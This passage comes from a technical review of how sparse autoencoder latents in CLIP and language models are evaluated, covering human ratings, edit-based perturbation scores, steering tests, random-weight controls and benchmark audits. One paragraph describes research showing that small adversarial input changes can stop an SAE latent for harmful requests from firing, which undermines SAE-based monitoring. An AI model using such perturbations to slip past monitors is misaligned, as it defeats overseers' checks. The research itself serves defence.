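| First portrait and car | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Second portrait and car | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.756 |

The score is 0.756 / 1.16, or 0.65. If the car's activation rose to 0.8, the score would fall to 0.39.

To validate the score, Pach and colleagues showed online workers two grids of 16 photographs, each containing the top images for one unit, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They tested 1,000 pairs of units and took the majority vote of three answers for each pair. The units came from CLIP, two SAEs trained on it, and an SAE trained on SigLIP. People chose the unit with the higher score 82.8 percent of the time. Agreement was 56.6 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 percent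 when they differed by more than 0.8.

The overall figure overstates agreement in ordinary use because the team selected pairs to cover the whole range of differences about equally. According to the preprint's appendix, latents in one of the CLIP SAEs had an average score of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Two latents picked at random would therefore typically differ by about 0.2, and at that difference people agreed with the score only 66 to 71 percent of the time.

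The score also depends heavily on the vision model that compares the images. CLIP's original neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 but 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. A score of 0.5 would be high with DINOv2 but unremarkable with the smaller CLIP, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same vision model.

SAE latents generally scored higher than the original neurons, though the comparison did not include an untrained SAE. In the largest dictionaries, the best latent scored 1.00 in every CLIP layer the team tested. These scores may reflect how rarely the latents fire more than how well they match concepts. If a latent fires on only two images, its score is the similarity between them, so two near-identical photographs are enough to produce a 1.00.

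Visual similarity also differs from a shared concept. The "trio" latent might score poorly because photographs of three people can look very different, while a latent for plain white backgrounds might score well. Workers were asked which images looked more similar, a question with the same bias. The study therefore supports using the score to measure how uniform a latent's images look to people, but it doesn't establish what the latent represents.

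### How inspectors go wrong

People see patterns easily, especially in a handful of examples, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in randomly drawn sentences. Researchers can measure how often this happens by mixing random sets in with the real ones without telling the annotators. Asking annotators to predict new cases is a further safeguard, because an imagined pattern will not help them.

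Knowing the label beforehand makes this worse. Someone who has just read "trio" will look for groups of three and may not notice that every photograph also shows a sports team. Asking inspectors to write their own labels first, as CFM's annotators did, avoids the problem. If inspectors must rate proposed labels, some of those labels should belong to other latents to provide a baseline.

Researchers can also bias the result by choosing which latents to show. Borowski and colleagues tested this by comparing randomly selected units with ones that other researchers had picked as especially interpretable. The hand-picked units scored only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the experiment had few participants and an easy task, so it could have missed a real difference. The safest remedy is to draw latents at random and report the result for all of them. If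 60 of 100 random latents are clear, the true share of clear latents in a large dictionary is probably between 50 and 70 percent.

Whether raters need expertise depends on the latent. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay participants and people familiar with neural networks, but their task used everyday photographs, where knowing about networks is little help. Most people, however, lack the subject knowledge to judge whether a latent responds to a particular family of DNA sequences, or to tell a bird's throat from its breast reliably enough to check the attributes in CUB. For such latents, the raters should include people who know the subject, and the study should report their agreement separately from that of the other raters.

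## Changing the concept and watching the response

A latent can agree well with human annotations and still respond to something else. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs show an umbrella, 50 show rain, and 45 show both. A latent that responds only to rain would have an F1 score of 0.90 for "umbrella". More photographs of the same kind would not expose the error, but removing the umbrella from a rainy scene would, because the latent would keep firing.

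Researchers can change the input and watch the latent to test what it responds to, or change the latent and watch the model to test what the latent does. The two tests can give different results because the encoder and the decoder are separate. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, points out that a decoder direction can be exactly right even if the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present.

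### Image pairs that differ in one concept

Replacing one word in a text is often enough to change one concept. Isolating a concept is harder with images, because two natural images almost never differ in only one respect. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, which usually also differ in style and stroke width. Its remedy is to pair images from the two groups so that the total distance between their vectors is as small as possible. This assumes that images with similar vectors are alike in everything except the concept being tested.

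Klotz and colleagues edited the images instead. They used Flux2, an image-editing model, to make two collections:

- **synCUB** has 2,933 pairs that show the same bird before and after a change to one of 43 attributes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. Flux2 received the original photograph and a second one showing the new attribute, with instructions to preserve the bird's identity, pose and background.
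- **synCOCO** has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, with one kind of object removed from the second image. The pairs cover 79 of COCO's 80 kinds of object. The team did not add objects, because many additions would look unrealistic, such as a car where a table had been.

Image classifiers flagged pairs in which the edit seemed to have failed, and four of the researchers reviewed the flagged pairs by hand. For synCOCO, they also reviewed every pair the classifier passed and rejected 36 percent of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, they kept unflagged pairs without a full review. Reviewers later checked a sample of these blind and rejected 10.7 percent, so roughly one in ten unflagged pairs may be faulty. A faulty pair can count against a good latent. If the edit failed to add spots, for example, a "spotted breast" latent should not activate, but the test counts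 its inactivity as a failure.

### The perturbation score

The test uses the small groups of latents that the matching procedure assigned to each attribute. A group fires if any of its latents does. For each pair of images, the group's response is

δ = (1 if the group fires after the edit, otherwise 0) − (1 if it fires before the edit, otherwise 0).

It is therefore +1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add for the attributes that the edits added and Δ_rem for those they removed. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

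TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose each of 100 edits turns a plain breast into a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on in 56 pairs and off in 6, so Δ_add is +0.50. The "plain" group switches off in 41 pairs and on in 6, so Δ_rem is −0.35. The score is 0.50 − (−0.35) = 0.85.

The maximum score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where every edit is a removal and Δ_add is set to 0. A score of 0.85 would therefore be moderate for synCUB's birds but very good for synCOCO's everyday scenes. A group that always fires scores 0, and so does one that switches on and off at random, because its changes cancel out. The rain latent would also score about 0 for "umbrella".

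A high score does not show that the response is selective, because an edit may also switch groups that belong to other attributes. Klotz and colleagues measured this separately and found that, on average, groups for untouched attributes changed state 12 percent of the time on synCOCO and 21 percent on synCUB, which they consider low. But if the second figure covers all 312 bird attributes, a typical edit switches the groups of about 65 attributes it was not meant to change. Some of this switching is expected, because attributes such as "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a latent for yellow.

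### When better matches respond less

For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, the matching score rises with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaks early and then falls sharply. A larger TopK dictionary can therefore match the annotations better while responding less reliably when the attribute changes. The table shows how the TAPAScore varies with dictionary size in each design.

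| SAE | synCUB, CLIP | synCOCO, CLIP | synCUB, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls at large sizes | peaks at 256–512, then falls less sharply |
| BatchTopK | closely follows the matching score | falls at large sizes | fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | closely follows the matching score | rises to 2,048, then levels off | highest at the largest sizes |
| JumpReLU | fairly stable | falls only at 4,096 | peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately |

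This may be because latents in larger dictionaries are tied to particular species, though the team did not test this. If most birds with spotted breasts in CUB are thrushes, a latent for spotted thrushes will match the annotations well but may not fire when an edit puts spots on a gull. The label "spotted breast" would then be too broad for that latent, and this would be hard to detect from the annotations.

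Across all the designs and sizes, SAEs with higher matching scores tended to have higher TAPAScores on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend using both scores and choosing a moderate dictionary size, though the Matryoshka results with DINOv2 do not fit that advice. A low TAPAScore may mean that the latents are poor, but it may also mean that the annotations led to the wrong match or that the edit barely changes CLIP's representation of the image.

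### Changes that should not matter

A dependable latent's activation should also stay the same when the concept does. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to a language model's input that would alter which concepts the SAE seemed to find. Tiny changes were enough in most of the scenarios they tried, and the model's own activations barely changed, so the fragility was mainly in the SAE.

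This matters most when someone has a reason to manipulate the SAE's readings. A latent for harmful requests could work well on ordinary text and still fail to activate on a request that an attacker has slightly altered. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE readings may be unsuitable for monitoring models without denoising or other processing. Because they searched for damaging changes, their result does not show how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect. The paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring that.

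### Editing CLIP through its latents

Zaigrajew and colleagues changed the latents directly. They encoded an image, raised the value of one latent, decoded the result into a new CLIP vector, and gave that vector to a system that uses CLIP vectors.

Their first example is an image search that starts from a photograph of an Irish police vehicle. They raised the "germany" latent from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30. The original photograph remained the closest match, though its distance grew. A German police vehicle became the second match, replacing a vehicle that the paper calls Irish in one place and British in another. The edit seems to have changed the country but kept the kind of vehicle.

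These are very strong edits. Raising a latent to 20 adds a component about 70 percent as long as a typical CLIP vector, and even activations above 15 are very rare in this SAE. The outcome also follows partly from how the latent was named. It is called "germany" because its direction lies near the embedding of that word, so adding a large amount of it is much like adding the word to the search.

The second example is the gender classifier for CelebA, which takes CLIP's vectors as input. For a photograph of a woman, strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and strengthening "blondes" moved it towards female. The associations were the same for a photograph of a man, with a moderate effect for "glasses".

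The classifier has a single layer, so it computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and converts it to a probability. If w is the list of weights and d is the latent's decoder direction, raising the latent by an amount a changes the sum by a(w · d). Unless the system rescales the vector first, this change is the same for every photograph, so one example is enough to establish the sign of the effect. But the sign depends only on the angle between w and d, so a latent for men's faces in general, wrongly labelled "bearded", would also move the prediction towards male. The pattern could also arise by chance, since three arbitrary directions would all push the way their labels suggest one time in eight.

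Single-image demonstrations like these show that an edit can have the expected effect, but not how often it does, what else it changes, or whether other latents would do the same. The effect may also be specific to one system, which is why *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* tests each latent against one output of the network at a time. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) finds that steering CLIP with an SAE can worsen classification of images that the SAE reconstructs badly, and switches the steering off for those images.

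### Steering a whole dictionary

Steering means changing a latent to move the model's output towards a concept. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how precisely this works for many units inside CLIP's image encoder. Only 10 to 15 percent of the neurons and SAE latents were steerable, but the SAEs provided thousands more steerable units than the original model.

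Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, compared steerability with interpretability for all 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP. They labeled each latent with CLIP-Dissect and used the strength of the match between label and latent as the interpretability score. To measure steerability, they set one latent at a time to a fixed high value in LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its image encoder. They then gave LLaVA a plain white image, asked it to say in exactly one word what the image showed, and measured how close the answer was to the latent's label. The table groups the latents by whether they fall above or below the average on each score.

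| | Above-average steerability | Below-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average interpretability | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Below-average interpretability | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Of the more interpretable latents, 49 percent were also above average for steering, compared with 41 percent of the others. A well-matched label therefore only weakly predicts whether a latent will steer the model, even though the steering score depends on the label. If the label is wrong, a latent that reliably produces its true concept will count as a failure.

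### Detecting a concept and producing it

Research on language models offers one explanation for such gaps. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which reflect the words the model has read, from output features, which influence the words it writes. The researchers project a latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much the probability and rank of the leading token on the list rise when the researchers amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

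One latent in an early layer fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately does not make the model write about anything primary. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat the word "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produces a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

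Few latents score high on both measures. Input features are most common in early layers and output features in late ones. Failure to steer is therefore weak evidence against a label that describes what a latent detects. The "school" result supports the label "primary", because the model behaved as if it had read that word. The label would be wrong only if it were meant to predict what the model will write.

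The distinction also affects how useful steering appears to be. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores steering from 0 to 2, Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores, which raised the SAE's score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later layer. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The AxBench study concluded that even simple baselines steer better than SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform those baselines.

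Some latents may have a function that no concept describes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) contrasts a latent for Paris with operations such as copying a sequence of random words. The Paris latent could be relevant to questions about capitals, European cities or tourism. A latent that helps with copying might do the same job whatever the words mean, in which case a label based on its top examples would not describe that function.

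### Side effects on other concepts

A steering test usually measures whether the target concept changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, also measured the effect on other concepts. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings". This let them control how strongly two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, were correlated in the SAEs' training data.

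Most latents tracked no more than one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier restricted to a small number of latents kept improving as that number rose to at least ten. For most methods, latents matched concepts less well when the correlation between two concepts rose above 0.5. The same could happen with an SAE trained on photographs in which umbrellas and rain nearly always appear together.

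For steering, the team picked the latent with the largest estimated effect on each concept and set it to five times its highest normal value. They then used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. Their selectivity score is

selectivity = (size of the change in the target concept) / (total size of the changes in unrelated concepts).

The ratio of the intended change to the combined change in unrelated concepts averaged 0.25 to 0.33 in 11 of 12 conditions, so the unrelated changes together were three to four times as large as the intended one. Each target had seven to nine unrelated alternatives, such as "past tense" or "news", which on average changed very roughly 40 to 50 percent as much as the target. A few latents were far more selective, with scores above 1.

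Steering with two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the latents hardly interfered with each other. However, each one still changed concepts unrelated to its target. Separate directions inside the model therefore do not guarantee separate effects on its output.

A label can be right even if activating the latent has side effects. If a model associates science with good news, activating a perfect science latent could make its output more positive. The edits were also far stronger than anything the model would normally produce, and the sentences covered only four simple concepts. Still, the experiment shows that changing a latent that tracks one concept can affect other concepts too.

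### Interpretability scores and steering scores

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether SAEs with better automated interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured steering with AxBench, in which a language model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a text that only repeats the concept word, such as "hair", does not count as a success.

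The two rankings of the SAEs had a Kendall's tau of 0.30, which means they agreed on the order of about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active latents.

The team then kept only latents that, when amplified, strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores roughly doubled or more, rising from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, for example. But tau fell to 0.08, which is about 54 percent agreement and not clearly different from chance. For these latents, interpretability scores barely indicated which SAE would steer best.

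This comparison covers whole SAEs, each represented by 100 latents, so it does not show whether a well-described latent steers better than a poorly described one in the same SAE. The CLIP results address that question more directly, and the advantage there was 49 percent to 41 percent. Good steering would not prove that a latent corresponds to a real concept either, because Korznikov and colleagues found that even partly random SAEs can do well on causal editing tests.

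## Comparison with random, untrained and retrained dictionaries

Passing a test is evidence that a latent has learned a concept only if latents that have learned nothing usually fail it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for their number, so some passed by chance. Some latents can pass a test by chance in the same way when an SAE has tens of thousands of them.

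Suppose 90 percent of the latents in a trained SAE pass a test, and 10 percent of those in a random SAE do. If a latent is equally likely to come from either SAE, passing the test raises the probability that it came from the trained one from 50 to 90 percent. If 87 percent of the random SAE's latents pass, the probability rises only to 51 percent.

Researchers have used several comparisons of this kind, which differ in what they leave to chance.

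| Comparison | What changes | What it means if the results are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained SAE | All the SAE's weights are random | The test does not depend on training the SAE |
| Partly frozen SAE | The encoder or decoder stays at or near its random start | The test does not depend on learning that part |
| SAE on an untrained network | The network's weights are random, but the SAE trains normally | The test does not depend on what the network learned |
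| Retrained SAE | The random start, the dictionary size or the training data | The latents that return do not depend on that choice |
| The network's own neurons | There is no SAE | The SAE adds nothing on this test |

A label can still be correct when a trained dictionary scores the same as a random control. A latent with a random decoder direction may fire on words of kindness, in which case "kindness" correctly describes when it fires. But the equal scores undermine the further claim that the network itself uses that direction to represent kindness.

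### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, formed by adding up about 20 of 3,200 features with random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the true numbers, which nobody can ensure for a real model.

When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The team argues that TopK did better because its strict limit on every input leaves training less room to find another solution that reconstructs well.

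In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one in 16 data points to one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, so the failure looks larger than it would if features were weighted by how often they occur. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent for nearly 99 percent. If TopK recovered the most common features, the ones it missed rarely appeared. The other designs missed features that account for nearly half of all occurrences, and the reconstruction score did not reflect this.

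Unlike the features in this test, real features are also correlated. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features form hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder direction was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. With 100 active latents, it rose to 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others. They nevertheless attribute TopK's lead to the artificial setting, because TopK had no such advantage over its own random controls on a real language model.

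### SAEs with random parts

Those controls are ordinary SAEs with one part held at or near its random start:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions never change. Training adjusts only when each latent fires.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction may move, but its cosine with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions never change. Training adjusts the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

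The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

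The probing test picks the one latent that best distinguishes examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how accurately a classifier can identify the concept from that latent alone. Guessing would score 0.50. The causal editing test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France", replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

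On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, though the paper's abstract gives the soft-frozen score as 0.87. The abstract also reports near-ties between control and fully trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single control achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder.

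The fully frozen SAEs usually did worse than fully trained ones. Freezing the decoder cut the editing score from 0.72 to 0.55, and with a frozen encoder only about 30 percent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Across all models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it was better in all 30 on reconstruction.

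The soft-frozen SAE came closest, but it can still learn a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can also have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so 0.6 would be a large change. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is negligible. This rules out exact alignment with the feature but not partial alignment. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a latent fires and therefore what an interpretability test measures.

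There is also evidence for the opposing view. When the team raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the component in a new direction to 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The decoder directions of ordinary SAEs may also move less during training than users assume. In one unconstrained JumpReLU SAE, most of the improvement in reconstruction came in the first 5 percent of training, while most decoder directions stayed close to their starting points.

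In two settings, the controls tie with the fully trained SAEs on editing because the trained SAEs barely work either. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would miss the intended change entirely but preserve everything else. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53 on the language model Llama-3-8B and 0.51 on a later layer of Gemma. One frozen SAE trained on Llama-3-8B collapsed during training, so that it explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing.

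Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design, on the same data and with the same settings, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. They attribute the strong probing scores partly to chance matches in such large dictionaries.

They also compared trained and random SAEs on four layers of a smaller CLIP model by looking at images that activated rarely firing latents. Some trained latents in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Trained latents did not always look clearly different from random ones, which makes visual inspection weaker evidence that training worked.

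### Untrained networks and untrained SAEs

A control can also randomise the network and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, SAEs for the random networks had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for the trained networks.

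The latents in such an SAE may still be meaningful, because a random network carries information about its input. A latent could fire reliably on the word "harbour" and receive an accurate description, but it would not be evidence of anything the network had learned, because the network was never trained. The same doubt applies more to CLIP's "h" latent, whose examples share only a letter, than to the "trio" latent, whose captions express "three people" in several different ways. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline, along with measures of how abstract a latent is.

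For images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose weights were all random. Only its own two measures, the matching score and the perturbation score (TAPAScore), reliably distinguished the two. Both measures compare latents with concepts that people specified in advance, and there is no reason to expect a random latent to match those concepts.

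This check is easier to pass than the one by Korznikov and colleagues, because a completely random SAE has learned nothing in its encoder or decoder. Matching and perturbation scores depend on when latents fire, so an SAE with a trained encoder and a frozen decoder might do well on both. Passing the easier check shows that the measures respond to training, which is necessary, but not that they can identify the network's own features.

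### An audit of the benchmark

David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* applied similar reasoning to SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. It examined six measures, beginning with how much their scores vary when the SAE stays the same. Chanin ran each test five times with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

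| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Two of these tests remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased classifier, for instance on data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much removing the gender latents reduces the bias. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

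These thresholds help interpret the frozen controls, though they come from a different SAE. The probing gap, 0.69 against 0.72, is too small to be reliable from single runs of the five-dataset test. The interpretability gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is small but probably real. Causal editing scores change very little when the test is repeated, but they vary much more when the SAE is retrained, with standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05 between training runs. The frozen SAE's slight lead in average score, 0.73 against 0.72, therefore isn't meaningful.

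Chanin then followed SAEs through training. With 500 latents removed, scores on both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin concludes that nobody should use these two tests to evaluate SAEs.

The other measures were poor at detecting the small differences that designers usually care about. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The measures also ranked the variants almost independently of one another, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed more from each other.

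A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, so the audit also used SynthSAEBench, which supplies 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it and added controls with random weights, a control with shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect SAE built from the true features. Spurious correlation removal correlated negatively with true quality when it removed many latents. Automated interpretability and causal editing, the two measures on which the soft-frozen SAE did best, need real language, so nobody has checked them against known features in this way.

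The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable measure overall. The audit attributes this to the larger number of datasets and more careful fitting of the classifiers, and recommends the same changes for the other tests. Even this version did not reliably separate variants of the same design.

### Whether a latent returns when the SAE is retrained

If a direction is a property of the network rather than of one SAE training run, a retrained SAE should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared between seeds. Latents differed between seeds across three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs,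 even at equal sparsity.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully breaks up the activations but does not give a complete and universal list of the features the model uses. A latent labelled "smile" might therefore pass every earlier test yet be absent from a retrained SAE. That SAE could still represent the concept but divide it differently between latents.

The frozen controls would do badly on this test. If two latents from different seeds each kept a cosine of 0.8 with their own random start and otherwise turned towards the same feature, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Studies of stability commonly require 0.7, which these latents would reach only if each one's cosine with its start fell to about 0.55 or lower. A direction that reappears after retraining from a different random start has therefore moved a long way towards something that both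 SAEs found. The starts must be different because, in this example, corresponding latents in two SAEs with the same start would have a cosine of at least about 0.64 even if the SAEs learned unrelated things.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume a model builds its activations from a fixed list of features, only a few of which are present in any input. If the inputs are varied enough, no other list of the same length can describe the activations exactly with as few features at once. A longer list does not reduce that number, and a shorter one at least doubles it for some inputs.

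Real SAEs are too small to hold the whole list, so the central result concerns which features a small one finds. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and T(m) the total of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. An SAE with m latents that reconstructs well enough will recover feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose there are five features, with shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and that C is 5. With three latents, T is 0.03, so the result guarantees the features with shares of at least 0.15, which are the first two. With four latents, T is 0.01 and the bar falls to 0.05, which adds the third feature. Larger SAEs should thus keep the common features and add rarer ones, provided that the number of active latents is suitable.

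Peng and colleagues tested whether the directions in smaller SAEs recur in larger ones. They used two models that turn whole texts into vectors, one from Google and one based on Llama. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent for one model and 69.4 percent for the other had a match in every larger SAE. When they compared the latents' activations instead, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 percent. More common latents were more likely to recur.

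They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26 and 59 percent of the SAEs' directions matched between collections. As a control, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data varies most. Typically about 1 percent of those directions matched, and at most 15 percent, so similarity between the collections does not fully explain the SAEs' agreement.

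The two studies measure different things, so both results could hold for the same model even though they seem to conflict. Peng and colleagues start from small dictionaries, which should contain mostly common features, and look for those features in larger ones. The 70 percent that persisted amounts to about 2,900 directions, or 2 percent of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose compare two large dictionaries with each other, including all their rare latents, which the theory does not guarantee. Peng and colleagues also studied only the final vectors of embedding models, not the hidden layers of a model that writes text. CLIP's output is more like those final vectors.

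Their work also suggests that some defects of SAEs go away as the SAEs get larger. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, one polysemantic latent fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. The SAE with 131,072 latents had a separate latent for each.

Feature absorption showed a similar pattern for text beginning with "a". In the smallest SAE, one latent fired on 88 to 100 percent of the items starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent still fired on all the "ah" items but on only 24 to 39 percent of each of the other groups, which now had their own latents. The match with "a" improved again in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest, so too tight a limit on active latents may have caused it.

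Karvonen and colleagues also found less absorption when more latents were active, but absorption worsened as their SAEs grew to 65,000 latents, so the recovery at large sizes may not be general.

The theory also implies that when one concept always comes with a broader one, as baked potatoes do with potatoes, several decoder directions for the narrower concept reconstruct equally well, all with the same pattern of firing. A "baked potato" latent could therefore fire on exactly the same inputs in two SAEs but have a different direction in each. When testing whether a latent returns in a retrained SAE, comparing both directions and activations avoids mistaking this difference for instability.

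Retraining an SAE tests whether a feature is stable, but the feature's label needs separate evidence. For example, two SAEs could both learn a latent for posed portraits that people mislabel "smile".

### The model's own neurons as a baseline

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too polysemantic to study. In Bricken et al. (2023), a rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron of a small language model. If neurons in current models are easier to interpret, an SAE latent has to do better than a neuron to justify the extra training. Neurons also have the advantage of not changing with the SAE's random seed.

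Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as SAEs do. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) and argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition, including the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames flaws in the design of early vision models and weak tools for studying them.

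In the essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

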